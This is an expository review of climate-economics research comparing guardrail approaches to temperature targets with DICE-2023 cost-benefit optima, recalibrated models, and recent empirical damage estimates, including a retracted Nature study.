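Bossy, Ciais and colleagues (2025), in *Spaces of anthropogenic CO2 emissions compatible with climate boundaries*, ran a similar inverse calculation with four guardrails: warming below 2°C, sea-level rise below 5 cm per decade, a fall in ocean pH of less than 0.2, and preservation of the Arctic's summer sea ice. They put the sea-ice boundary at 1.7 ± 0.2°C of warming.

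The researchers generated about 15,000 possible paths for temperature and carbon dioxide up to 2500. In all of them, warming stays below 2°C and eventually settles at 1.5°C. They then used a simple climate model called Pathfinder to calculate the emissions that would produce each path. They discarded any path that required implausibly fast changes or the removal of more than 10 GtC a year from the air, which is more than the world emitted in 1995. They repeated this with 1,500 versions of the model, each with different but realistic physics.

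The safety level is the share of these 1,500 versions in which at least one path stays within the boundary. The table shows the safety level for three sets of conditions.

| Boundary | No carbon removal, emissions peak in 2025 | Removal up to 10 GtC a year, peak in 2030, net zero in 2050 or later | Removal up to 10 GtC a year, peak in 2030, net zero before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming | 11% | 80% | 90% |
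| Sea-level rise | 10% | 78% | 89% |
| Ocean acidity | 10% | 71% | 87% |
| Arctic sea ice | 5% | 37% | 55% |
| All four | 4% | 35% | 55% |

Adding boundaries to the 2°C limit cuts the safety level from 80% to 35% in the middle column. Most of this drop comes from the sea ice boundary, which has a safety level of 37% by itself. Bossy and colleagues define that boundary by temperature, so much of the drop comes from imposing a stricter and less certain temperature limit.

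The calculation also gives the latest year in which emissions can peak. For a safety level of 67% on all four boundaries, that year is 2026, even with the maximum amount of carbon removal. For the warming boundary alone, it is 2031. On sea level, delaying the peak from 2025 to 2031 means that the world must reach net zero 24 years earlier, in 2055 instead of 2079.

Ocean acidity matters most when the researchers allow solar radiation management, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. If emissions peak in 2035, it raises the safety level for all four boundaries from 1% to 63%. But it does not remove carbon dioxide, so it does little to limit ocean acidification. At a safety level of 67%, even the largest amount they considered would delay the latest emissions peak compatible with the acidity boundary by only six years. Under a temperature limit alone, reflecting sunlight would look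 like a much better substitute for cutting emissions than it is.

These safety levels overstate the chance that a particular policy will succeed. The successful path can differ between versions of the model, and a government has to choose one path without knowing which version is closest to reality. Bossy and colleagues also ignore cost and politics, and they count on carbon removal only after the world has made the deepest conventional cuts in the IPCC's scenarios.

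### Hard limits and a single measure of welfare

Petschel-Held and colleagues concede that a hard limit does not fit the usual economic model, in which a decision-maker maximizes one measure of welfare. Such a decision-maker would respect the limit only if damage rose extremely fast just beyond it.

The earlier example, which uses invented numbers, shows how fast damage would have to rise beyond the limit. At 2°C, allowing a little more warming saves 4% of output per degree, while damage increases by only 1.4% of output per degree. An optimizer would stop at 2°C if damage beyond that point rose by at least 4% per degree, nearly three times as fast as before. If cutting emissions cost twice as much, damage would have to rise by at least 8% per degree. For the limit to be justified at any cost, damage would have to rise infinitely fast.

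The council's formula sets the cost at infinity for any temperature above 16.6°C, but nobody has found evidence of a catastrophe at exactly that point. Petschel-Held and colleagues accept that large thresholds may exist, such as the melting of the West Antarctic ice sheet, but say that scientists cannot yet locate them reliably. An optimizer should therefore treat them as a risk that increases gradually with temperature. This weakens the case for stopping at any particular temperature, just as an unknown threshold did in Margolis and Nævdal's model of a pollutant.

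Petschel-Held and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that people do not usually optimize. They appeal to the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which someone who cannot compare everything on one scale looks for an option that is good enough in each respect. A climate policy is good enough if it stays within all the guardrails, and the choice among such policies remains open. They add that governments already work this way, and have agreed on limits for sulphur dioxide and ozone-depleting gases without comparing costs and benefits in detail.

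These precedents show that governments can agree on limits, though not that they chose the right ones. Simon's idea also offers little help when no option is good enough, as happened with the bound of 0.1°C per decade. Someone then has to decide which standard to lower and by how much, which requires the comparison the method was meant to avoid.

Petschel-Held and colleagues do not present their approach as a complete substitute for cost-benefit analysis. They note that an analyst can convert it into a cost-benefit analysis by replacing each hard limit with a damage curve that rises smoothly around that limit. But they consider it unrealistic to expect governments to agree beforehand on how to weigh human lives, species and future generations against money.

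### Are the bounds arbitrary?

The half degree that the council added to the interglacial maximum is easy to criticize. Without it, the limit would have been 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, and the same three equations would give a long-run allowance of about 980 GtC after 1995 instead of 1,550 GtC. More than a third of the allowance therefore comes from a margin that the council chose simply to be generous.

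Petschel-Held and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds involve value judgements and what they call "soft knowledge", but argue that any climate target does, and that their method separates these judgements from the science. Politicians and others negotiate the window, with advice from scientists, and the model then calculates what follows from it. Different decision-makers may choose different windows, and anyone who finds the half degree too lenient can remove it and see what changes.

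This is a reasonable answer for the temperature limit, which people can discuss without training in economics. A pure time preference of 1.5% a year is just as explicit, but few people could guess how much warming it implies. The answer is less convincing for the limit on the rate of warming, because a reader who sees "0.2°C per decade" would not know that it includes a guess about how much damage economists had overlooked.

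Dowlatabadi (2000), in *Bumping against a gas ceiling*, objects that setting physical limits avoids the contentious questions of what a policy costs, how to value its benefits, how to discount them and who should pay. This criticism applies to the 1995 window because neither of its bounds includes the cost of cutting emissions. Petschel-Held and colleagues suggest adding a guardrail for that cost, such as a maximum loss of output. This would rule out ruinous policies, but every path inside the window would still count as equally acceptable. The guardrails alone would therefore give no reason to prefer 1.5°C of warming to 1.9°C, even if the lower figure cost almost nothing more to achieve.

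## DICE: how a model finds an optimal warming

Unlike the German council's guardrails, DICE ranks every emissions path. Nordhaus began developing it around 1990 by adding a climate to a standard model of economic growth, in which a society consumes less today and invests the difference so that it can consume more later. In DICE, society can also give up consumption to cut emissions. A computer searches for the mix of consumption, investment and emission cuts that produces the highest total welfare. The optimal warming is the warming that results from this mix.

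Barrage and Nordhaus published the current version, DICE-2023, in March 2024. It treats the world as a single economy and runs from 2020 in five-year steps. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes the DICE-2023 damage function as the latest in the series, and *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) still uses the model.

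### Output, damage and the cost of cutting emissions

World output in each period is:

*Q* = (1 − *Λ*) × (1 − *Ω*) × *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7

Here *K* is the capital stock, *L* is population and *A* is productivity. Population rises from 7.8 billion towards a ceiling of 10.8 billion, and productivity grows on a schedule the modellers set in advance. *Ω* is the share of output lost to climate damage, and *Λ* is the share spent on cutting emissions. People consume or invest the rest.

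The damage function is *Ω* = 0.003467 × *T*², where *T* is warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius. At 3°C the loss is 3.1% of output, which Barrage and Nordhaus built up from three parts. Published studies of climate impacts imply a loss of 1.6%, about half the total. A separate study of tipping points adds 1.0%. The last 0.5% is the modellers' own allowance for harms that nobody has reliably quantified.

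The formula depends only on the current temperature, not on how fast the world warmed or how long it has been warm.

The abatement cost is *Λ* = *θ* × *μ*^2.6, where the control rate, *μ*, is the share of emissions that policy prevents and *θ* is the cost of preventing all of them. In 2020, *θ* is 11% of output. It falls to 2.7% by 2100 as clean technology gets cheaper and the economy uses less carbon. Because of the exponent, preventing half of all emissions costs about a sixth as much as preventing all of them.

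*θ* depends on the price of the "backstop technology", a set of technologies that could replace all fossil fuels. Barrage and Nordhaus put this price at $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2050, the median from a group of detailed energy models. They acknowledge that this is higher than some estimates for renewable energy or carbon capture. A lower price would make deep emissions cuts cheaper and reduce the optimal warming.

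### From emissions to temperature

In 2020 the model economy emits 0.291 tonnes of industrial carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output before any policy. This ratio initially falls by 1.5% a year even without climate policy. The model adds emissions from land use, then reduces the total by the control rate. The same rate applies to methane and the other greenhouse gases that people can cut.

The carbon dioxide that remains goes into four reservoirs, which empty at different speeds. They empty more slowly as cumulative emissions rise, because oceans and land become less able to absorb carbon. In detailed carbon-cycle models, 30% of a release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon is still in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a release of 5,000 billion tonnes. Earlier versions of DICE left out this slowdown.

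The extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre, is:

*F* = 3.93 × log₂(*M*/*M*₁₇₆₅) + the contribution of other gases

*M* is the amount of carbon in the air, so each doubling adds 3.93 watts. The temperature responds in two parts: Barrage and Nordhaus set the fast part at 0.44°C per watt, with a time scale of about four years, and the slow part at 0.324°C per watt, with a time scale of 236 years. A doubling of carbon dioxide therefore warms the world by about 1.7°C within a decade or two and by another 1.3°C over the following centuries. The total of 3.0°C matches the IPCC's central estimate.

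### The welfare function

The quantity that the computer maximizes is:

*W* = sum over all periods of *L* × *c*^(1 − *η*)/(1 − *η*) × *Π*

Consumption per person is *c*, and *η* is the elasticity from the Ramsey rule. Multiplying by *L* gives every person alive in a period the same weight. The discount factor *Π* reduces the weight of later periods. In earlier versions it depended only on pure time preference, *δ*. DICE-2023 replaces *δ* with a rate that also allows for risk:

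*δ* − ½*η*²*σ*²*t* + *βπ*

The middle term reflects uncertainty about long-run growth, measured by *σ*, which is one percentage point a year. Because growth might turn out badly, it makes sense to save more for the distant future, so the rate falls as *t*, the number of years ahead, increases. With *η* at 1, the rate for benefits a century away would be half a percentage point lower.

The last term matters more. Investors demand a premium, *π*, of about 5% a year for holding assets that lose value when the whole economy does badly. The "climate beta", *β*, measures how far investments in cutting emissions share this risk. Barrage and Nordhaus set it at 0.5, which adds 2.5 percentage points to a risk-free return of 2% and gives a near-term discount rate of 4.5%. More than half of that rate depends on *β*, and they concede that estimates of *β* have little empirical basis. If *β* were zero,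 the near-term rate would be 2%. With a constant rate of 2%, the model's optimum is about 2.1°C.

### Where the solver stops

The solver replaces the model's curved relationships with straight-line approximations around a trial path, finds a better path and repeats until it can't improve welfare. This method doesn't guarantee the best possible solution, but Barrage and Nordhaus say that years of use have never suggested a different one. DICEModel.jl, an independent version written in another programming language, provides a check on the calculation but not on the assumptions. Its *DICE2023 (single region) Results* reproduces the official temperatures almost exactly, but its figures for the social cost of carbon in 2020 don't match.

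On the optimal path, preventing one more tonne of emissions costs about as much as the harm that tonne would do. In DICE's abatement formula, preventing a share *μ* of emissions costs *θμ*^2.6, so the last tonne prevented costs the backstop price times *μ*^1.6. For 2050, the backstop price is $515 and the optimal control rate is 39%, which gives 515 × 0.39^1.6, or about $114. Barrage and Nordhaus report a carbon price of $115 for that year.

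The harm takes longer to add up. A rough estimate uses the model's coefficients and assumes that about half of each tonne stays in the air. A billion tonnes of carbon dioxide then warm the world by about 0.0005°C. At the 2020 temperature of 1.25°C, damage rises by 2 × 0.003467 × 1.25, or about 0.9% of output, per extra degree. With world output at roughly $130 trillion, each tonne does about 55 cents of harm a year.

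That harm continues for centuries, and it grows by about 3% a year at first because the economy expands and each further bit of warming does more damage. The discount rate starts at 4.5% and falls. Discounted and summed over all years, the harm comes to $50 a tonne on the optimal path. The discount rate is only slightly higher than the growth rate of the harm, so a small change in the discount rate changes the total a lot. A constant rate of 3% gives $87, and 2% gives $176.

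In 2050, the social cost of carbon on the optimal path is $125, while the carbon price is $115. The two would be equal in a simpler model. They probably differ because DICE applies a single control rate to carbon dioxide and the other gases but uses different equations for their effects on temperature.

### A nearly flat peak

The table compares four of the published scenarios. The extended Paris scenario assumes that governments keep their 2030 pledges and then continue to tighten policy slowly.

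| | Current policy | Paris pledges, extended | Optimum | 2°C limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming in 2100 | 3.6°C | 3.0°C | 2.6°C | 2.0°C |
| Share of emissions prevented in 2050 | 10% | 27% | 39% | 55% |
| Climate damage in 2100 (% of output) | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Gain over current policy ($ trillion) | 0 | 85.4 | 119.7 | 107.3 |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020 ($ per tonne) | 66 | 61 | 50 | 75 |

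The gains are differences in the present value of all future consumption, which is $6,659 trillion at the optimum. The 2°C limit gives up $12.4 trillion of that, about 0.2% of the total, but still achieves 90% of the possible gain over current policy. The social cost of carbon is higher under the limit because a binding limit works like a damage curve that rises steeply at 2°C.

Barrage and Nordhaus explain the small difference by saying that the "wealth hill is flat" at its peak. In 2100, for example, abatement and damage together take about 4% of output under either policy. According to the abatement formula, abatement costs about 1.7% under the optimal policy, with damage of 2.3%, and 2.6% under the 2°C limit, with damage of 1.4%. The limit does worse mainly because of earlier decades. In 2050 it costs over half a percent of output more than the optimal policy but reduces that year's damage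 by less than 0.1%.

The $12.4 trillion is a substantial sum, about a tenth of a year's world output, but it is a modest premium for anyone who suspects that the damage function is too low. Ciriacy-Wantrup's comparison of conservation with insurance depended on a small premium, and the premium is small in DICE-2023. This does not prove that 2°C is the right limit, since a limit of 1.9°C or 2.2°C would also produce close to the maximum welfare in the model.

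The extended Paris scenario is only about 0.4°C warmer than the optimum in 2100, but it forgoes $34 trillion, nearly three times as much as the 2°C limit. This is partly because its warming keeps rising, to 3.6°C by 2150, while warming on the optimal path falls back to 2.3°C. The comparison is not quite even, because the solver found the cheapest way to stay below 2°C, whereas Barrage and Nordhaus fixed the Paris path by assumption.

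The optimum and the 2°C limit also require the same emissions cuts at first. Both prevent 24% of emissions in 2030, the most the model allows by then, compared with 6% under current policy. In 2040, the optimum prevents 31% and the limit 42%. A government that rejected the 2°C target on cost-benefit grounds would therefore still have had to cut emissions as fast as one that accepted it, at least until 2030.

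### What it takes to reach 2°C

The optimum moves a long way when the inputs change. These are the official results for other discount rates and for damage of 9% of output at 3°C, about three times the standard estimate:

| Assumption | Optimal warming in 2100 | Social cost of carbon in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.58°C | $50 |
| Discount rate of 5% | 2.93°C | $32 |
| Discount rate of 4% | 2.77°C | $49 |
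| Discount rate of 3% | 2.49°C | $87 |
| Discount rate of 2% | 2.07°C | $176 |
| Discount rate of 1% | 1.81°C | $485 |
| Damage tripled | 1.89°C | $124 |

Barrage and Nordhaus conclude that the 2°C target passes the cost-benefit test with either tripled damage or a discount rate of 2%. With the 2% discount rate, optimal warming is very slightly above the target in 2100 but falls to 1.73°C by 2150. With tripled damage, it is already below 2°C in 2100, so a somewhat smaller increase in damage would be enough to justify the target.

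The flat peak helps explain this sensitivity. Because welfare barely changes between 2°C and 2.6°C, a moderate change in the assumptions can move the peak from one to the other. The model therefore provides much stronger evidence that current policy is too weak than that either temperature is the better target.

Barrage and Nordhaus treat a 1.5°C limit as infeasible. Emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years, which would require either losing about 75% of output or cutting emissions implausibly fast. The run that enforces the limit gives a social cost of carbon of $3,557 a tonne for 2020, a sign that the model has broken down.

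The limit is infeasible partly because of restrictions that the modellers imposed. The control rate can rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years, and it cannot exceed 100% before 2120, so the world cannot remove more carbon dioxide than it emits until then. They also ruled out reflecting sunlight. In a test run for their 2023 draft, they lifted the restrictions on the control rate and the model met the limit, at a present-value cost of almost $1,000 trillion. The model could also meet a target that allowed warming to pass 1.5°C and come back down, since with a 1% discount rate the optimal path returns to 1.49°C by 2150.

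### How the optimum fell from above 3°C

Nordhaus's recommended warming has not moved steadily in one direction. According to the philosopher Kelleher's *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize*, Nordhaus's 2013 book *The Climate Casino* gave 2.8°C as the optimum. The optimum was higher in the 2016 version of DICE. *The disconnect between economics and climate science* (2019), from the Union for Radical Political Economics, traces the well-known 3.5°C figure to a 2017 article by Nordhaus. The printed text of his Nobel lecture says only "over 3°C", although critics often attribute the 3.5°C figure to the lecture. Kelleher found a slide from the lecture that showed 4°C.

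The lecture also described a compromise between the two methods. Nordhaus tried limiting the average temperature over a long period instead of the peak, which would suit slow processes such as the melting of ice sheets. His cost-benefit optimum peaks above 2°C but is close to the path that holds the 200-year average to 2°C.

The most visible change in DICE-2023 is the higher damage estimate. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025) lists the damage coefficients of three versions of the model. At 3°C of warming, they imply losses of 1.3% of output in the 1992 version, 2.0% in the 2016 version and 3.1% in the 2023 version. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the latest coefficient as almost twice the 2016 one, but by these figures it is about 1.5 times as large.

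Higher damage cannot explain the whole drop to 2.6°C. In his lecture, Nordhaus also ran the 2016 model with damage 3.5 times as high, or about 7% of output at 3°C, and the optimum was still 3°C in 2100. With damage of 9%, DICE-2023 gives an optimum of 1.9°C. The gap of more than a degree is too large to be due mainly to the somewhat higher damage estimate.

Other changes must therefore have mattered a great deal. In the 2016 version, policy could reduce only industrial carbon dioxide, so warming from other gases and land use was unavoidable. DICE-2023 lets policy cut these emissions too, which increases the amount available to cut in 2020 by 40%. It also has a new carbon cycle and a discount rate that allows for risk. Projected warming under current policy also fell, from more than 4°C in the lecture to 3.6°C. Barrage and Nordhaus left a breakdown of these effects to future work in their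 2023 draft and have not published one. Hänsel and colleagues had already found an optimum close to 2°C by making their own changes to the 2016 version.

### Can anyone test the damage function?

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the damage function the most contested part of such models. Nobody has observed a modern economy in a world 3°C warmer, so every estimate extrapolates from smaller temperature changes or from differences between places.

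Past projections from DICE offer a partial test of the model. The 1992 version projected a carbon dioxide concentration of 399 parts per million and warming of 1.17°C for 2015. DICE-2023 gives 402 parts per million and 1.15°C for that year. The economic projections were much less accurate, and Barrage and Nordhaus call their history "a complete disaster". The 1992 version put world output in 2015 at $42 trillion, compared with a later figure of $118 trillion, though part of this gap comes from a switch to exchange rates based on purchasing power. No comparable test exists for the model's damage estimates.

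Barrage and Nordhaus reply that their scenarios stay within the function's 4°C range for about the first hundred years. This is a good defence of the comparison between 2°C and 2.6°C, but a weaker one of the $119.7 trillion gain over current policy, because warming under current policy reaches 4.9°C by 2150. That estimate therefore relies on the part of the curve they trust least. A smooth curve cannot settle the separate question of whether damage might rise abruptly or have a small chance of being catastrophic.

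### Harms the estimates leave out

URPE points out that, according to the manual for Nordhaus's model, monetary estimates of damage omit important factors. The 2024 paper also states that most of the studies behind the 1.6% leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest.

Barrage and Nordhaus's answer is the extra 0.5% of output, along with the run that triples total damage. No calculation links this allowance to the harms it is supposed to cover. The same is true of the German council's step from 1–2% of output to 5%. The council's adjustment was much larger, and the evidence does not show which was closer.

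The tripled estimate is more useful because it shows how large the omitted damage would have to be. To justify 2°C at the standard discount rate, total damage at 3°C would have to exceed the model's 3.1% of output by several percentage points. Someone who thinks lost species, storms and conflict add that much can defend the Paris limit on cost-benefit grounds without rejecting the method.

### Damage that slows growth

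In DICE, warming reduces each year's output but does not affect productivity, which rises on a preset schedule. Damage can slow growth only by leaving less money to invest. If warming also lowered productivity each year, the losses would accumulate.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* includes an alternative damage function of this kind, in which 3°C of warming reduces the annual growth of world output by about 0.6%. If this means 0.6 percentage points, 50 years at that temperature would leave output 26% lower than it would otherwise have been. Under the standard function, the loss would still be 3.1%.

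Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that methods of estimating damage give widely different results, and say that their 0.5% allowance also covers recent research missing from their survey. That allowance is far too small to represent a loss of 26%. But growth-based estimates can produce absurd results over long periods. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* applies one growth-based damage function to individual countries and finds that warming can eventually bring cold countries such as Mongolia, Iceland and Finland benefits worth thousands of times their baseline output. A small effect on growth that is plausible for a decade may not be plausible for a century, so the growth-based studies give a reason to doubt the 3.1% figure but don't provide a reliable replacement.

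### A world that acts together

Every scenario assumes that all countries take part and charge the same carbon price. The optimal scenario has them start in 2025. Nordhaus explained in his lecture why such cooperation is unlikely. Suppose a country spends $100 on cutting emissions and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, but only $20 of that damage would have occurred within its own borders. The country loses $80, even though the world as a whole gains $100.

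Barrage and Nordhaus call the assumption highly optimistic and present the optimum as a benchmark for judging other policies, not as a forecast. They know that imperfect cooperation would make policy less effective but do not know by how much. Unlike accounting for missing damage, accounting for imperfect cooperation raises the optimal warming, because the same global cut costs more when only some countries make it. Kelleher reports that the optimum in *The Climate Casino* rose from 2.8°C to 4°C when Nordhaus assumed low participation.

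The estimate that a fixed limit of 2°C forgoes only 0.2% of the present value of consumption also assumes that every country cuts emissions wherever it is cheapest. If fewer countries took part, the optimum would move further from 2°C and the limit would cost more to keep.

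## Recalibrated models that put the optimum near 2°C

In a 2020 paper, Hänsel and colleagues kept the structure of the 2016 version of DICE but replaced its inputs one at a time, recording the optimal warming in 2100 after each change. The optimum went from 3.5°C to 2.0°C, even with Nordhaus's own discounting. No such breakdown has been published yet for the 2023 version.

### Seven changes to DICE

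Two of the changes concern physics. The 2016 version models the carbon cycle with linear equations that fit very high cumulative emissions but leave too much carbon dioxide in the air when emissions are lower. Hänsel and colleagues replaced them with the carbon cycle from FAIR, a simple climate model that was central to the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. They also adjusted the temperature equations to match more detailed climate models. Together, these changes lowered the optimum by 0.5°C, to just below 3°C.

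That drop occurs because the world warms less for the same emissions under the new carbon cycle, not because policy is stricter. Each tonne does less harm, so the social cost of carbon falls, and in most runs the best date for reaching zero emissions moves later. Later work supports the correction. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reports that Folini and colleagues compared the 2016 climate equations with detailed models and found the equations miscalibrated. DICE-2023 uses a version of FAIR.

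The third change was to the damage function. The 2016 version puts the loss from 3°C of warming at 2.1% of output, based on a survey that counted some estimates more than once. Hänsel and colleagues used a survey by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner that corrects for this and gives 6.7%. The optimum fell to 2.2°C. Nordhaus had tried damage of about 7% in his Nobel lecture, and his optimum was still 3°C, so most of the difference probably comes from the climate equations, which had made low temperatures very hard to reach.

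For discounting, the researchers used a survey of 173 experts, each of whom recommended a pure time preference and an elasticity of marginal utility. They summarized the answers in two ways. First, they ran the model with each expert's pair of values and took the median result. Second, they took the median of each value separately, 0.5% for time preference and 1 for elasticity, and ran the model once. The second method gives a lower optimal warming, though few experts may have recommended that exact pair.

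The remaining changes concern what is feasible. The researchers assumed lower emissions of methane and other gases, taken from a scenario with strong climate policy. They allowed the world to start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits as early as 2050, instead of in the middle of the next century. Finally, they limited how fast the world could cut emissions, which raised the optimum slightly.

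| Optimal warming in 2100 | Nordhaus's discounting | Median of 173 runs | Median discounting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2016 version | 3.5°C | 3.1°C | 2.5°C |
| New climate equations and higher damage | 2.2°C | 2.0°C | 1.7°C |
| Lower emissions of other gases | 2.0°C | 1.8°C | 1.5°C |
| Carbon removal and speed limits | 2.0°C | 1.8°C | 1.4°C |

In the final model, 76% of the experts' views on discounting give an optimum below 2°C, and 32% give one below 1.5°C. The 76% is a share of survey answers, not the probability that 2°C is the right limit. The experts gave their opinions only on discounting, and a different damage estimate would change both percentages.

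The 2.0°C in the first column is harder to dismiss because it keeps Nordhaus's discounting. Its weak point is that the model takes the path for methane and other gases as an input, so it does not weigh the cost of cutting them. Without the change to that path, the optimum under his discounting would have stayed near 2.2°C.

The lower temperature also requires a higher carbon price. With Nordhaus's discounting, the 2020 price is $82 a tonne in the updated model, compared with $37 in the original. The median of the 173 runs is $119, and the median discounting values give $208. Hänsel and colleagues note that most of these prices are well above what even ambitious governments charged in most sectors.

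### Why the optimum can settle near 2°C

Glanemann, Willner and Levermann (2020), in *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, reached a similar answer with a different method. They started from a 2015 study in which Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel used historical data to estimate how temperature affects a country's economic growth. Because DICE calculates its own growth path, Glanemann's team could not insert these effects directly. They repeatedly adjusted the damage function in the 2013 version of DICE until a run without climate policy reproduced the estimated losses.

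The recalibrated optimum is 2°C if doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by 2.9°C. It rises to 2.4°C if a doubling brings 4°C of warming, and falls well below 2°C if a doubling brings only 2°C. If the climate proves more sensitive, a government committed to a 2°C limit must cut emissions further, whereas a cost-benefit planner may conclude that 2°C has become too expensive and accept more warming.

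Glanemann and colleagues argue that their result does not depend on a precise damage estimate, because the cost of limiting warming rises without bound as the target approaches today's temperature. In the earlier invented example, damage is *T*² percent of output and abatement costs (4 − *T*)² percent, so the optimum is 2°C. Halving the damage raises it to 2.7°C, and doubling the damage lowers it to 1.3°C. If abatement instead costs 0.36(4 − *T*)²/(*T* − 1.2) percent, which becomes infinite at 1.2°C, the optimum is still 2°C, but halving or doubling the damage moves it only to 2.2°C or 1.8°C.

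This explains why quite different damage estimates can give similar optima. It also means the 2°C result depends on where the cost curve becomes steep. Glanemann and colleagues assumed no large-scale carbon removal this century, which keeps the steep part close to today's temperature. The steep part also shifts to higher temperatures as the world warms, so an optimum calculated after decades of delay would be higher even if the damage estimate stayed the same.

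The optimum is still somewhat uncertain despite the steep curve. When the researchers resampled the historical data 1,000 times, the likely range was about 1.8°C to 3°C, with a median of 2.1°C. The low end is close to the central result because costs rise so steeply there, but the optimum can be much higher if damage turns out to be small.

### How far the optimum can move

In *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, van der Wijst, Hof and van Vuuren (2021) used a simple model to combine five social and economic futures with three choices each for damage, climate response, abatement cost and pure time preference, giving 405 combinations.

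They also found an optimum near 2°C when they assumed damage close to Glanemann's estimate, medium abatement costs and a low discount rate. But other published values for abatement costs and discounting gave optima between 1.1°C and 3.5°C. In a future with rapid growth based on fossil fuels, the optimum was between 3°C and 4.5°C. The damage function accounted for 58% of the variance in the optimum, the discount rate for 15%, abatement costs for 14% and the climate response for only about 2%. Glanemann and colleagues found that the climate response mattered more, probably because DICE has longer delays between emissions and warming.

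The phrase "passes the cost-benefit test" can mean that a 2°C limit is better than no climate policy, or that it is better than every other policy. The first claim is much easier to show. With medium or high damage, the benefits of the cheapest path to 2°C exceeded its costs in 95% of the combinations. With the damage function from the 2016 version of DICE, they did so in only 40%. Even when that path does better than no policy, a somewhat higher or lower limit might do better still.

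Some of the same researchers later gave the damage estimates a firmer basis. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello and colleagues, 2023) used separate models to estimate the physical impacts on farming, fisheries, energy, labour, river floods, transport and sea-level rise. The study fed these impacts into a detailed model of the world economy to calculate the loss of output, then used the resulting damage functions in three integrated assessment models.

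With the medium damage function, warming of about 3°C by 2100 cost 10–12% of output, and all three models put the optimum at 1.8–1.9°C. The optimum was 2.8–3.1°C with the low damage function and 1.5–1.7°C with the high one. The choice of model hardly mattered by comparison. Changing the pure time preference from 0.1% to 3% moved the optimum by about 0.7°C, half as much as changing the damage function.

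At their medium settings, avoided damage was worth 1.5 to 3.9 times the cost of cutting emissions. These ratios leave out biodiversity, health and tipping points, so the researchers regard their temperatures as conservative. But the low damage function still gives an optimum well above 2°C.

### Larger damage estimates

Most statistical studies of climate damage compare a country's economic growth in warmer and cooler years, and assume that only the country's own weather matters. Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*, dropped this assumption by adding global average temperature and rainfall to three well-known models of this kind.

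The table shows the median loss of world output in 2100 under very high emissions, compared with a low-emissions future.

| Original model | National weather only | With global weather |
|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues (2015) | 28% | 86% |
| Kahn and colleagues (2021) | 4% | 19% |
| Kotz and colleagues (2024) | 11% | 40% |

Neal and colleagues suggest that trade usually protects countries from bad weather, because a country with a poor harvest can import food from one with a good harvest. This is harder when many countries have a bad year at once. When the researchers used the combined results to replace the damage function in DICE-2023, the optimum fell from about 2.7°C to 1.7°C.

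They acknowledge that world temperature has varied much less than national temperatures, so the past provides little guide to a much hotter world. The average temperature projected for 2100 under very high emissions is about 14 standard deviations above the historical average in their data. To estimate losses at that temperature, they extend a straight-line relationship that they say is almost certainly wrong when temperatures are so high. The real losses could be smaller if people adapt, or larger if the heat causes new kinds of damage.

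Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate that 1°C of warming eventually reduces world output by more than 20%. They put the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a tonne, compared with $50 on DICE-2023's optimal path. When they apply the same method to national instead of global temperatures, they get a loss of 3% and a social cost of carbon of $149 a tonne, but neither the temperature effect nor that carbon figure is statistically significant.

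Bilal and Känzig looked at years when the world was unexpectedly warm, to separate the effect of temperature from long-run growth. In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, the drop in output, scaled to a 1°C temperature shock, reached 14% after six years (95% confidence interval 6% to 22%). Some of the warmth fades during those years, so the estimated effect of permanent warming is larger.

They attribute about half of the effect to extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which depend on the global climate and the oceans. They do not find that trade can explain the gap between the national and global estimates. Their result supports Neal and colleagues' estimate of the damage but not their view of its likely cause.

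A world temperature series has only one value per year, however many countries are in the data. Anything else that affects the whole world economy in warm years could distort the estimate. Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and found similar effects in data going back to 1860, which makes a coincidence less likely. Still, their estimate implies that world output per person would be more than 20% higher today without the warming since 1960. They argue that such a loss could go unnoticed because it built up slowly amid ordinary economic ups and downs.

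If they are right, cooperation also becomes less of a problem. In Nordhaus's example, a country pays for emission cuts that mainly benefit others. Bilal and Känzig calculate that a tonne of emissions harms the United States alone by more than the roughly $80 it costs to prevent. A large country would then have reason to cut emissions even if others did not.

### A retracted estimate

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* that projected climate damage of $38 trillion a year by 2049. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, used the study in its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

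Critics found an error in the data for Uzbekistan, where output appeared to collapse by 90% in 2000 and recover a decade later. The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast* reports that removing the country reduced the projected loss of world output from 62% to 23% in 2100, and from 19% to 6% in 2050.

Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, also objected that the study underestimated its uncertainty because it treated regions as more independent than they are. Ten regions that share one national recession do not provide ten separate pieces of evidence about temperature. In the published critique, which Retraction Watch (2025) quotes, he argued that the results were not statistically significant after a proper correction.

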